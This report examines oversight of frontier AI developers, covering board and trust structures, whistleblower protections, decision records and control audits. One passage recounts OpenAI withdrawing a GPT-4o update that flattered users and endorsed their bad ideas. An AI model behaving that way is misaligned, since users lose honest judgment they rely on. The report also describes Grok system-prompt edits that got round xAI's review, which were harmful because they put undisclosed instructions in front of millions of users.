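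Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. According to the company's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, its founders thought this insufficient because the legal form permits directors to consider the public's interests but doesn't make them accountable to the public. So they created a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company, and gave it the right to elect most of the board.

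The trust has five seats, one of them vacant in October 2026. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) names four trustees: Neil Shah, a global health executive who chairs the trust; Ben Bernanke, a former head of the Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees. Trustees now elect their successors for one-year terms, which they can renew indefinitely.

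When Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, it added a second centre of power alongside the trust. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters. The ordinary shares that the public can buy carry the other 49.9%. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that the final version kept this arrangement. The general vote elects three of the seven directors, and the trust elects the other four.

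Suppose outside investors propose an annual audit of everyone with access to the model weights, and the founders oppose it. The founders' special share would defeat the proposal by 50.1% to 49.9% even if every ordinary share voted in favour. The founders also own ordinary shares, so the real margin would be wider. If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote, the special share's votes are split in the same proportion as the ordinary votes, and the investors would win with a majority of the ordinary votes.

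Suppose the board votes on delaying a model's release, with the trust's four elected directors in favor and the other three against. The delay passes, but it would fail if one of the four changed sides. The trust can normally replace a director it is unhappy with, but one of its four seats is an exception. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch reporting, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the trust's choice for this "designated" seat, or its decision to remove the director without cause. Anthropic's employees then decide. If the director who changed sides holds this seat and the employees side with management, the director stays and the release goes ahead.

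Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the trust with the employees' help. This is true of the designated seat, which is enough to decide a close vote. But the founders need the employees' votes, and the employees might side with the trust. Employees vote through a special class of stock that pays nothing, and Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that they lose this stock if they join a rival.

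The trust also keeps its majority only if it fills its seats. One of its four directors resigned in May 2026, and the seat was still empty in late October. This left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, two of whom were Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer loops, found that the charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie. If the board had split three to three on whether to stop a release by management, Dario Amodei would generally have had the deciding vote.

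Because the trust controls most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules. Nasdaq exempts such companies from requirements to have a majority of independent directors and to leave executive pay and the choice of directors to independent members, but they must still have an independent audit committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, an executive, on the nominating committee, which can challenge the trust's choice for the designated seat.

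### Who would stop a release at Anthropic?

The trust can't directly order Anthropic to hold back a model. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, according to Anthropic's prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They have to act mainly through the directors they elect. Those directors could do much more than delay a model, since a board majority can ordinarily dismiss the chief executive. If they dismissed Dario Amodei, he would keep his board seat, because it is filled through the founders' share, and the company would face much the same test that OpenAI did in 2023, when its board dismissed Sam Altman.

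Anthropic's safety framework gives the trust one more direct power. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, explains that the board and the trust must both approve the company's risk report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to dangers other developers create anyway. This gives the trust a veto when the company relies on an argument it would find very tempting under pressure. But management writes the report, so it has a lot of influence over whether the report appears to rely on that argument.

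For other releases, the public documents do not make clear when a decision must go to the board. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement to defer to the board. He called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

The board has a safety and risk committee. In October its members were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors. Neither is an AI researcher, so they need someone to interpret the evaluations, though Narasimhan has long experience of deciding whether a product has passed enough trials to sell. The September charter also required the company to give the trust advance notice of some major actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

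Sharma suggests that boards should make companies work out the cost of a 90-day delay before they approve a launch. Anthropic could evidently afford one. Zinner reports that about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's contractual commitments fall due in the year after September 2026, or roughly $17 billion every 90 days. Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from its share sales. Even if a delay stopped all customer payments, which is very unlikely, that money would cover the commitments for well over a year. Anthropic's board therefore couldn't plausibly refuse to delay a model on the grounds that the company would run out of cash.

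Outside shareholders could do little if the trust neglected its job. To sue to enforce the trust agreement, an investor or group must have held at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year and must keep them throughout the lawsuit. At the offer price, a stake of that size would cost tens of billions of dollars. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an account by the trust's designers on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, calls the trust "a kind of modest experiment" and describes how a large enough majority of stockholders could change its terms without the trustees' consent.

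The trust's power has no expiry date, but the founders' special share lapses if the number of founders in their joint company stays below three for 90 days. After that, directors would serve staggered three-year terms, so replacing the board would take longer.

### Google, Meta and xAI

Founders also control the other large developers, with no trust or foundation to balance them. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half of the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company, through shares with ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg holds about 61% of the votes at Meta. Elon Musk held a little over 40% of SpaceX's shares and nearly 80% of its votes before the company bought xAI in February 2026. The ordinary shareholders of these companies can't elect any director if the founders object.

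Most directors of Alphabet and Meta are independent by stock exchange standards, meaning they don't work for the company or have large business dealings with it. But they still owe their seats to the founders. An independent director at Meta can ask Zuckerberg hard questions and vote against him, but he can decline to re-elect her.

At Alphabet, the board's audit and compliance committee reviews major risks. In 2024 the investment firm Trillium proposed amending the committee's charter to make it explicitly responsible for AI. Alphabet argued that its board already supervised AI, and the proposal failed. DeepMind, the British laboratory that Google bought in 2014, spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure with its own oversight of very powerful AI, until Google ended the talks in 2021. In 2019 Google set up an outside council to advise it on AI ethics, then closed it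 just over a week later after protests about some of the members.

Meta's board has an audit and risk committee, but the company's 2025 safety framework left decisions about dangerous models to senior executives. xAI gave up its status as a public benefit corporation in 2024. The board that now oversees its models must also oversee rockets and satellites.

Founder control helps safety in one way, by letting a founder delay a model without worrying that investors will replace him. Anthropic makes this argument for its own special share. But founder control offers no protection if the founder wants to rush a model out.

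Meta is also an example of how an outside authority can limit a founder. In a 2019 settlement that included a $5 billion fine, the Federal Trade Commission required the company, then called Facebook, to create an independent privacy committee on its board. An independent nominating committee chooses the members, and removing one requires a supermajority. The commission said this would end Zuckerberg's unfettered control over privacy decisions. A regulator could ask for the same protection for directors who oversee AI safety.

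### How bad news reaches the board

Directors meet a few times a year and hear mostly from executives. They need a second source for anything the executives would rather not tell them, and that source is usually an employee willing to take a risk.

California's SB 53 protects some of these employees. If an evaluator at a large developer believes that a manager dropped an alarming test result from a risk report, the developer may not punish her for telling the state Attorney General, a federal authority, her own manager or a colleague with power to investigate. The developer must also give her an anonymous internal channel for reporting and update her every month on what it has done about her report. At least once a quarter, it must share such reports with its officers and directors, except any officer or director whom the report accuses.

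If the company dismisses her, she has to show that her report contributed to the decision. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, which is a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway. A court can also make the company pay her legal fees.

The Act has some large gaps. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An ordinary engineer who notices a strange copy of the weights may not qualify. Contractors do not qualify, although they were the ones using Anthropic's models without biological filters. The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer broke the Act or that there is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Reporting is also only quarterly, so a warning that arrives the day after one report could wait almost three months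 for the next, by which time the model may be on sale.

Other laws cover some of the people whom SB 53 leaves out:

- Illinois has similar protections in its new Act.
- New York's RAISE Act has none, but the state's general employment law protects workers who report illegal conduct or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.
- In the EU, whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.
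- Sarbanes-Oxley requires the audit committees of listed American companies to take anonymous complaints about accounting, and protects staff who report suspected fraud on shareholders.

Anthropic is now subject to Sarbanes-Oxley because it is a listed company. An employee could probably use that law if they think the company has misled investors about safety, but could not if they only think a model is dangerous.

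A legal right to speak is less useful to employees who have signed it away or think they have. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, often the largest part of their pay. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, expected to lose about 85% of his family's wealth. The promise was also confidential, so a director or regulator might have taken a former employee's silence as a sign that nothing was wrong.

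Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision, though his signature was on company documents that allowed it. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares, and it released former employees from the promise. A few weeks later, a group of mostly former OpenAI employees called on all AI companies to drop such agreements and to create anonymous channels to their boards. Anthropic then acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had included similar promises, and told the people who had signed them that they were free to raise safety concerns.

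OpenAI later published its full whistleblowing policy. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, noted that no other company it had assessed had done so. Publishing the policy helps employees learn their rights before they need them, but they will also look at what happened to the last person who reported a concern.

In 2023, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an employee at OpenAI, wrote a memo arguing that the company's security was far too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its model weights. After a security incident, he shared it with some directors. He says that OpenAI gave him a formal warning for going to the board, and that when it dismissed him in 2024, it told him the memo was a major reason. OpenAI denies that his security concerns led to his dismissal and says it disagreed with many of his claims. Outsiders can't settle the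 dispute, but the directors got an important warning about security because one employee was willing to displease his managers.

### Enron's board and OpenAI's

Enron's directors would compare well with those of any AI developer. Robert Jaedicke, who chaired the audit committee, was an accounting professor and a former dean of Stanford's business school. Another director, Wendy Gramm, had run the federal agency that regulates futures trading. Most of the directors came from outside the company, and in 2000 *Chief Executive* magazine ranked the board among the five best in America.

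Fastow needed the permission of Enron's board to run his partnerships, but the board let them continue without finding out how much he was earning from them. Senate investigators also found that several directors had financial ties to Enron, which made the board less independent than it appeared. A better charter would not have helped much, because the directors made little use of the powers they already had.

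OpenAI's directors had a different problem in 2023. They asked for documents, found that the answers didn't match what they had been told, and used their strongest power by firing Sam Altman, the chief executive, yet they lost within days. The safety committee's power to halt a single release might have spared them that fight, so structure matters. But the directors also needed evidence they could show to the staff and a replacement who would stay on their side, and they had neither. They went through two interim chief executives in three days, and the first, Mira Murati, had supplied much of the material against Altman but then signed the employees' letter demanding his return.

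## Do developers keep records that can be checked?

As an OpenAI director, Helen Toner caught a false claim about GPT-4 by asking for the paperwork. Fraud investigators also rely on paperwork, usually after the people who could explain it have left or stopped talking. The records therefore need to show an outsider who decided what, when, and on what evidence. FTX's records didn't, partly because its founder encouraged staff to use auto-deleting messages.

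To pass, an AI developer would need at least seven kinds of record, besides the access logs for its weights:

- **Model versions:** which weights, instructions and filters customers were using on a given day.
- **Training changes:** what engineers altered between versions, and who agreed to it.
- **Evaluation results:** every run, including failures and runs that the company abandoned.
- **Release approvals:** who approved each release, and what they had read.
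- **Exceptions to the safety framework:** who granted each one, why, and until when.
- **Internal deployments:** which staff and AI agents used an unreleased model, and with which safeguards.
- **Incidents:** what happened, who learned of it and what they did, including near misses.

The company's computers should date each entry, and nobody should be able to edit an entry without leaving a trace. One common method is to store a fingerprint of each file, a short code calculated from its contents that changes if anyone alters the file.

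### A release decision near a threshold

Suppose a developer tests whether its new model, Model K, helps untrained volunteers plan a dangerous biological procedure. Its safety framework requires stronger safeguards if 60% of them succeed. In the test that the company relies on, 55% succeed, and it releases the model without the stronger safeguards. A good record of this invented decision might look like this:

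| Field | Entry | Question that nobody could answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Model K, with file fingerprint and version 12 of its instructions | Did the company test the model it released? |
| Rule in force | Framework of 5 January, threshold 60% | Did anyone move the threshold after seeing the results? |
| All results | 3 March: 25 of 40 succeeded (62.5%). 17 March: 22 of 40 (55%) | Did any run exceed the threshold? |
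| Exclusions | The head of evaluations rejected the first run because nine volunteers, eight of whom succeeded, had laboratory training. The test plan of 10 February barred such people | Did the company reject the run for a good reason, or because of its result? |
| Objections | A biosecurity researcher asked for a run with 400 volunteers, which would take six weeks | Did anyone warn that the evidence was thin? |
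| Reasons | The second result was below the threshold, and a filter blocks most biological questions | Why did the company go ahead? |
| Approval | The chief executive, by name, on 24 March at 16:10, before the release on 26 March | Who is responsible, and did they approve the release in advance? |
| Board notice | The company secretary sent directors the file, with the objection, on 25 March | Did the board know about the objection? |
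| Conditions | Larger run by 30 June, and stronger safeguards if it reaches 60% | Did the company do what it had promised? |

A stranger could redo the arithmetic from this record. Without the nine trained volunteers, 17 of 31 people succeeded in the first run, which is also about 55%, so rejecting that run looks fair. But the researcher also had a point, because with only 40 volunteers the margin of error is about 15 percentage points, and the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 70%. Reducing the margin to five points would take nearly 400 volunteers.

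An investigator might still think the release was reckless. But if the company had kept only the second result and a signature, the investigator would have had no reason to question the decision to release.

The timing of a record also matters. Wirecard's auditor produced minutes of meetings from 2016 and 2017 only days before KPMG finished its report in 2020. If Model K's developer filled in the form months later, after seeing how the release turned out, the reasons in it would be much weaker evidence.

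### What the law requires

| | What a developer must document | For how long | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Evaluations, reasons for release, safeguards, key decisions and serious incidents | 10 years after release for the main model documents, 5 years for incidents | The EU's AI Office, with a summary for the public where necessary |
| SB 53 (California) | Safety framework, summaries of risk assessments, critical incidents | 5 years for information redacted from published documents | The public sees the redacted documents. The Office of Emergency Services gets incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use |
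| RAISE Act (New York) | The same | The same | The public sees the redacted documents. An office in the Department of Financial Services gets the rest |

The EU's requirements are the closest to the Model K record. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a company that signs must give the AI Office a report explaining why it considers a model's risks acceptable, what safety margin it allowed, and what would make the explanation stop being true. The report must also describe how the company decided to go ahead. The company must hand over all evaluation results relevant to the risks, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation. When it updates the report, it must add a dated log of what changed and why.

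Under this code, Model K's developer would probably have to disclose both runs, but it is unclear whether it would also have to name the person who approved the release or report the researcher's objection.

The code is also loose about records of decisions. Companies must keep descriptions of their evaluations and safeguards for ten years, but they only have to "keep track of" their key decisions, under a separate paragraph that sets no retention period. They may leave information about those decisions scattered and compile it when the AI Office asks. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* describes the ten-year duty more broadly, as covering detailed records of risk management in general. If the narrower reading is right, a developer could have to reconstruct an old decision from whatever emails remain.

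A separate chapter of the code, on transparency, requires signatories to protect their model documentation from unintended alteration and keep it as evidence of compliance, according to the law firm Freshfields. Companies that build products on a model can ask for more information about it and should normally get an answer within 14 days.

The American laws require much less. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the Act's text, requires a developer to keep information for five years if it redacted that information from a published document. If Model K's developer published the 55% result and never mentioned the first run, it would have redacted nothing, so this duty would not cover the first run. The omission might still break the Act's ban on misleading statements, but the Act excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith.

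New York's law originally went further. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) reproduces the version that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025. That version required developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to keep the records for as long as the model was in use plus five years. Developers also had to report stolen weights if the theft was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. New York dropped both duties when it later amended the law to bring it into line with California's. The EU code requires companies to report such thefts within five days.

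Officials in both states must restrict access to the reports on internal use, and the public cannot obtain them or individual incident reports through public records requests. New Yorkers will get an anonymised summary of incidents from January 2028, according to the New York State Senate text. Confidentiality may encourage companies to be franker with officials, but the public then has to trust officials to notice any inconsistency.

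### Who changed Grok's instructions?

A developer can change a chatbot's behavior without retraining it by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. The edit takes minutes and can affect millions of answers, so it needs the same approval and record as any other release. In 2025, xAI twice blamed problems with its Grok chatbot on prompt changes that nobody had properly approved.

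In February users noticed that Grok's prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Fortune, 2025). xAI reversed the change, and Babuschkin said Musk had not been involved. VentureBeat quoted a former xAI engineer who asked whether people could really change the prompt without review.

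Three months later, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May (Gizmodo, *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy*). This time xAI had a review process, but the company said it "was circumvented" (Bloomberg Law, *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches*, 2025). xAI promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, publish its prompts on GitHub, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

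xAI's records were good enough to time the change to within minutes, and the company described what the new instruction did. But its statement did not name the person who made the change or explain how they got round the review. The company may know both. An outsider cannot tell whether xAI dealt with a careless engineer, a deliberate act of sabotage or an instruction from someone senior, and each would call for a different remedy. If it was an instruction from someone senior, it would be a case of management override, and stricter rules for ordinary employees would do little to prevent another.

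The new publication system soon proved incomplete. In July Grok posted antisemitic messages, and xAI apologised and blamed a code update that had been live for 16 hours. xAI quoted instructions that had encouraged Grok to offend people, but the software developer Simon Willison noticed, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, that one of those lines was missing from the published history. xAI was copying its prompts to GitHub by hand, and Willison suggested publishing each one automatically when it went live. That would be a better control because nobody could forget to publish a prompt or leave out an awkward line.

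According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), Anthropic and xAI published system prompts for their chatbots in November 2025, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did not. By April 2026, Willison (2026) was calling Anthropic the only major lab that published them. Anthropic's archive goes back to July 2024, but it omits the descriptions of the model's tools, and the published prompts do not apply to customers who use the model through the API. Companies that sign the EU code must at least give the AI Office the system prompt.

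In January 2026, when Grok was producing sexualised images of women and children, the European Commission ordered X, the social network where Grok operates, to keep all internal documents about the chatbot until the end of the year. GDN Online's *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents* reports that this extended an earlier order about X's algorithms and illegal content. The Commission had not yet opened an investigation into Grok, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission orders X to retain all documents relating to Grok*. Such an order is useful when regulators already suspect a problem, but it can't recover messages deleted before it was issued.

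### Late and missing model cards

Several disputes in 2025 were about model cards, the published summaries of a model's tests. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and published a card about three weeks later. It told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental". OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a card and said it would not publish one because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a card about six weeks later. In the meantime, Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities.

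Each company may have had complete test records all along. A late model card is evidence that a company broke a promise or gave the card low priority, but only weak evidence that nobody ran the tests. Still, customers who used Gemini 2.5 Pro in its first three weeks had no way to tell whether Google had run them.

SB 53 has since closed part of this gap. A developer's report is due by the day of release, and because the law classifies models by computing power, a company can't avoid the duty by relabelling the model. The "experimental" defence may survive in a narrower form, because giving outsiders a model mainly for evaluation does not count as a release under the Act. A developer would struggle to describe a fully public chatbot that way, but could try to make that argument for a large preview.

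### Deleted messages and data

The clearest court findings on missing records come from antitrust cases about Google's app store and search engine, not AI. For years, Google's internal chat system deleted many messages after 24 hours unless an employee chose to save them. Google left that choice to employees even when it was legally required to preserve evidence. In March 2023, Judge James Donato, who heard the app store case, found that Google had intended to keep the lost chats from being used in court. He later allowed the jury to assume that the chats would have hurt Google's case.

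Judge Amit Mehta did not punish Google in the search case in 2024, but he wrote that he was taken aback by "the lengths to which Google goes to avoid creating a paper trail". Google said it took its duties seriously and had handed over millions of documents. In early 2023 it began automatically saving the chats of employees who had a duty to preserve them. These cases show that a company with excellent engineers and plenty of storage kept a setting that destroyed evidence by default, though they do not show that Google's AI researchers deleted safety discussions.

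Authors who sued OpenAI for copyright infringement wanted to know why it had deleted two datasets of pirated books in 2022, before the lawsuits. OpenAI first gave the reason as "non-use", then argued that its reasons were confidential legal advice. In November 2025 a magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered it to hand over internal messages about the deletion. OpenAI said it disagreed with the ruling. Companies routinely delete unused data, often for good reasons, but a note written in 2022 recording the reason and who approved it might have prevented a long dispute.

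### Errors that companies disclosed themselves

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety framework and reported that it had completed one set of evaluations three days late and had been unclear about where staff should record changes to some evaluations. It judged that neither lapse had created much risk. Anthropic could report the delay only because someone had kept a record of both the deadline and the completion date.

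OpenAI disclosed a more important mistake in May 2025. A few days earlier, it had begun withdrawing an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. OpenAI had no evaluation for flattery. It wrote that its standard evaluations and trials with users had looked good, but that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. It released the update anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

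Outsiders learned from this account what evidence OpenAI had, which warning it discounted, and why. That is most of what the Model K record would contain, but they did not learn who made the decision. OpenAI also chose what to publish, and did so after the problem had become a public embarrassment, so its openness here is not evidence that it would be as open about a mistake nobody had noticed.

### Do stronger duties discourage candour?

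The researcher's written objection to Model K's release would be the best evidence against the company in any later lawsuit. Companies and their lawyers know this. In 2008, while regulators were examining its planned advertising deal with Yahoo, Google told employees to think twice before writing about contentious subjects and stopped saving chat conversations by default. A law requiring companies to keep every message would leave them with more records but less useful information, because some staff would talk in person instead or copy in a lawyer in the hope of making the message confidential.

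*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) argues that documentation protects responsible developers. American courts judge negligence by what was reasonable, even if the whole industry did something else. In a 1932 case, a court found that a tugboat's owner breached its duty of care by not having a working radio on board, although many tugs had none. A developer that can prove it weighed a risk carefully is therefore better off than one that can only say it followed common practice. The paper also cites nuclear industry research in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that good governance records can reduce liability and make insurance easier to get.

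This works best for companies that expect to look careful. A developer with a record of an ignored warning may be worse off than one with no record, and managers don't know in advance whether their records will help or hurt them. Kierans and colleagues also describe how organisations can complete all their paperwork and still stay silent about problems. Before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, Japan's nuclear industry followed formal procedures while practising what two researchers called "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge.

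Keeping everything also creates privacy and security risks. In May 2025 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected that the order violated its users' privacy. Its duty to keep new conversations ended that September. A detailed archive of failed safety tests would help anyone trying to defeat the safeguards.

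A narrower duty would avoid much of this. Companies could keep a short formal record of each important decision, with the evidence and any written objections attached, and let ordinary chats expire unless the law requires them to be kept. The release system could block a model's release until a named person had completed the record. Managers could still discuss the decision in unrecorded conversations, but one of them would have to sign for it. If a missing record counted against the company, as the lost chats did against Google, failing to complete one would be risky.

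Renée DiResta, who studies online manipulation, wrote after the May incident that companies should disclose when they manually adjust a model's behaviour in response to the news, a regulator or an executive's decision. She also wanted audit trails for models' outputs. Aviation offers a tested precedent for reporting near misses. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report safety problems confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report within ten days.

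Kierans and colleagues want developers to document the trade-offs behind risky decisions and the reasons for them. To encourage this, they propose that a federal body certify companies with good practices and that the law limit certified companies' liability, as it has for American nuclear operators since 1957. The limit would reduce the financial risk of being candid for developers, but it could leave victims of a very large accident without full compensation.

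## How can anyone tell whether the controls work?

A signed release record shows that somebody approved a model, but the signer may have barely reviewed it. Auditors therefore test a control's operating effectiveness as well as its design. For example, a rule that two people must approve access to model weights may be well designed, but it was effective all year only if people followed it even when the usual approver was on holiday.

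Auditors start with the design because a badly designed control isn't worth testing. If a rule lets a manager choose one of his own staff as the second approver, even perfect compliance would show very little about whether the control works.

### Four ways to test a control

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a developer's two-person rule operated last year. She has four usual methods:

- She can ask the approvers what they check. This quickly reveals misunderstandings, such as the Enron accounting chief's belief that his job was mainly to see that the right staff had signed. But people tend to describe the procedure as it should be, so American auditing standards do not accept asking as sufficient by itself.
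- She can observe an approver at work. People are more careful when someone is watching, and an afternoon in November tells her nothing about March.
- She can inspect the records of past requests. For each one she checks that the employee gave a reason, that a different person approved it before the access began, and that the permission expired on time. This covers the whole year, but the record of a click looks the same whether or not the approver read the request.
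- She can repeat the procedure. She takes the information the approver had and decides for herself whether to grant the request. If she would have refused several requests that the approver granted, the approvals were probably a formality.

She could also submit a few test requests with poor reasons and see whether anyone refuses them, much as companies send their own staff fake phishing emails. She would need permission from someone senior who would not warn the approvers.

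If software enforces the rule, the auditor may need to test each route to the weights only once, by trying to get in without a second approval, because the software should respond the same way every time. The auditor also has to find every route and check whether anyone changed the settings during the year. For example, Anthropic's biological filters were off for data-labelling contractors for eleven months, and testing the filters on the public product would not have revealed this.

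### How many approvals should she check?

Suppose employees made 1,200 requests for access last year. An auditor picks 25 at random and finds that all of them have a proper second approval. This is encouraging, but the sample could be clean by luck even if the failure rate were fairly high.

If a proportion p of all the approvals were faulty, the chance that one random approval is sound is 1 − p, and the chance that n of them are all sound is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the failure rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

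(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With n = 25, p is about 0.113, so the true failure rate could still be about 11%, or roughly 135 of the 1,200 requests. To lower the limit to 5%, the auditor needs n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) = 58.4, rounded up to 59 clean samples. Lowering it to 1% would take 299.

If one of the 59 approvals is faulty, the limit rises to about 8%. To bring it back to 5%, she would need a sample of 93 approvals with no more than one fault. Before enlarging the sample, she should find out what went wrong, since a forgotten form and a forged approval call for different responses.

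The formula assumes random sampling from a complete list that is much longer than the sample. If the developer chooses the 25 requests, or they all come from the month before the audit, the 11% figure doesn't apply. A complete list is harder to get than a random sample. A list of requests leaves out anyone who reached the weights without making one, whom the auditor most wants to find. She should start from the storage system's log of every time someone opened the files, and look for an approval that matches each entry. If the administrators can edit that log, she needs another source, such as the data centre owner's records of traffic.

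Even a perfect random sample often misses rare events. If one of the 1,200 requests was a theft, a sample of 59 has only about a 5% chance of including it. If the control lapsed completely for one week and 23 people got access, the sample has about a 30% chance of missing all 23. Sampling is good for discovering careless habits, but it can easily miss a single failure, which could be a disaster when model weights are involved.

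A computer can compare all 1,200 log entries with the approvals, which takes little work if both records are digital. The auditor can then use her sample for questions that are hard to automate, such as whether the stated reason justified the access.

### Internal audit

Someone has to run these tests regularly. In 2023, Schuett argued for internal audit using a standard model with three "lines". The first line is the people who do the work and operate the controls, the second is the risk and compliance staff who advise and monitor them, and the third is internal audit, which checks the other two. Even excellent safety researchers at an AI developer can't give the board an independent opinion on their own procedures. Schuett thought developers should adopt internal audit, an established practice, rather than invent a substitute, even if it would not be sufficient.

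Gomez and colleagues took up the practical questions in December 2025, beginning with what the auditors should examine. They distinguish three levels of audit:

| Level | Examples of what auditors test | Cost | Friction with releases | How quickly findings go out of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Dangerous-capability tests, filters | High | High | Quickly |
| System | Access to weights, logs, monitoring, incident response | Medium | Medium | Moderately |
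| Governance | Board oversight, release decisions, management override | Low | Low | Slowly |

The sampling exercise above belongs to the system level. Auditors with ordinary computer security experience could do most of it, whereas model audits need scarce AI specialists. Combining all three levels gives the best coverage and costs the most. An auditor who looks only at governance might confirm that a release committee met but not discover that the committee had received the wrong test results.

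A developer could employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm, or combine the two. Using employees exposes fewer secrets to outsiders, but employees may be less independent because their careers depend on the company. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a mixed team led by an internal chief audit executive, who proposes a yearly plan for the board to approve. The executive can keep the most sensitive material inside the company and bring in specialists for the rest.

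A yearly audit cycle alone would be slow for this industry. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a developer could release three between audits. They suggest auditing different subjects at different frequencies, because more frequent audits take time from the safety staff whose work the auditors are checking.

The most difficult trade-off is how much access to give an auditor. The paper sorts information into four kinds: structural, such as policies and organisation charts; procedural, such as internal reports and the designs of controls; operational, such as interviews and incident records; and technical, such as logs and code. With only the first two, an auditor could judge whether a control is well designed but would have little evidence that it operated. The other two would let her test whether it did, but they would also make her another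 insider whom a spy could recruit. Access that expires and secure rooms for reading sensitive material would reduce this risk but not eliminate it.

### A proposal for outside audits

Internal auditors work for the company, so the public has little reason to trust their findings. Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 that independent organisations audit frontier developers and publish their conclusions. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as addiction. The auditors would verify the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

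The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. At the first level, auditors depend heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues regard this as the best that existed when they wrote, and want it as a baseline for all frontier AI. Their near-term goal for the leading developers is the second level, where auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and assess the whole organisation. The two higher levels require even fewer assumptions but are not yet feasible.

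Basic controls are clearly in scope. Auditors could read governance records, interview staff, and examine how the company allocates its computing power and makes safety decisions. The public might get a redacted report, while the board, the executives and sometimes a regulator would get the full one. Auditors would state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would expire when those conditions change. A conclusion about access controls, for example, could lapse when the developer moves its weights to a new data centre.

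The proposal leaves open who should pay, but calls for urgent work on alternatives that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped write it, and they have an interest in the outcome because their organisations have since agreed to assess OpenAI.

### METR's staff inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Their role would be to "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments, report incidents", and help assess how the company trains its models, according to the passage quoted by Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*

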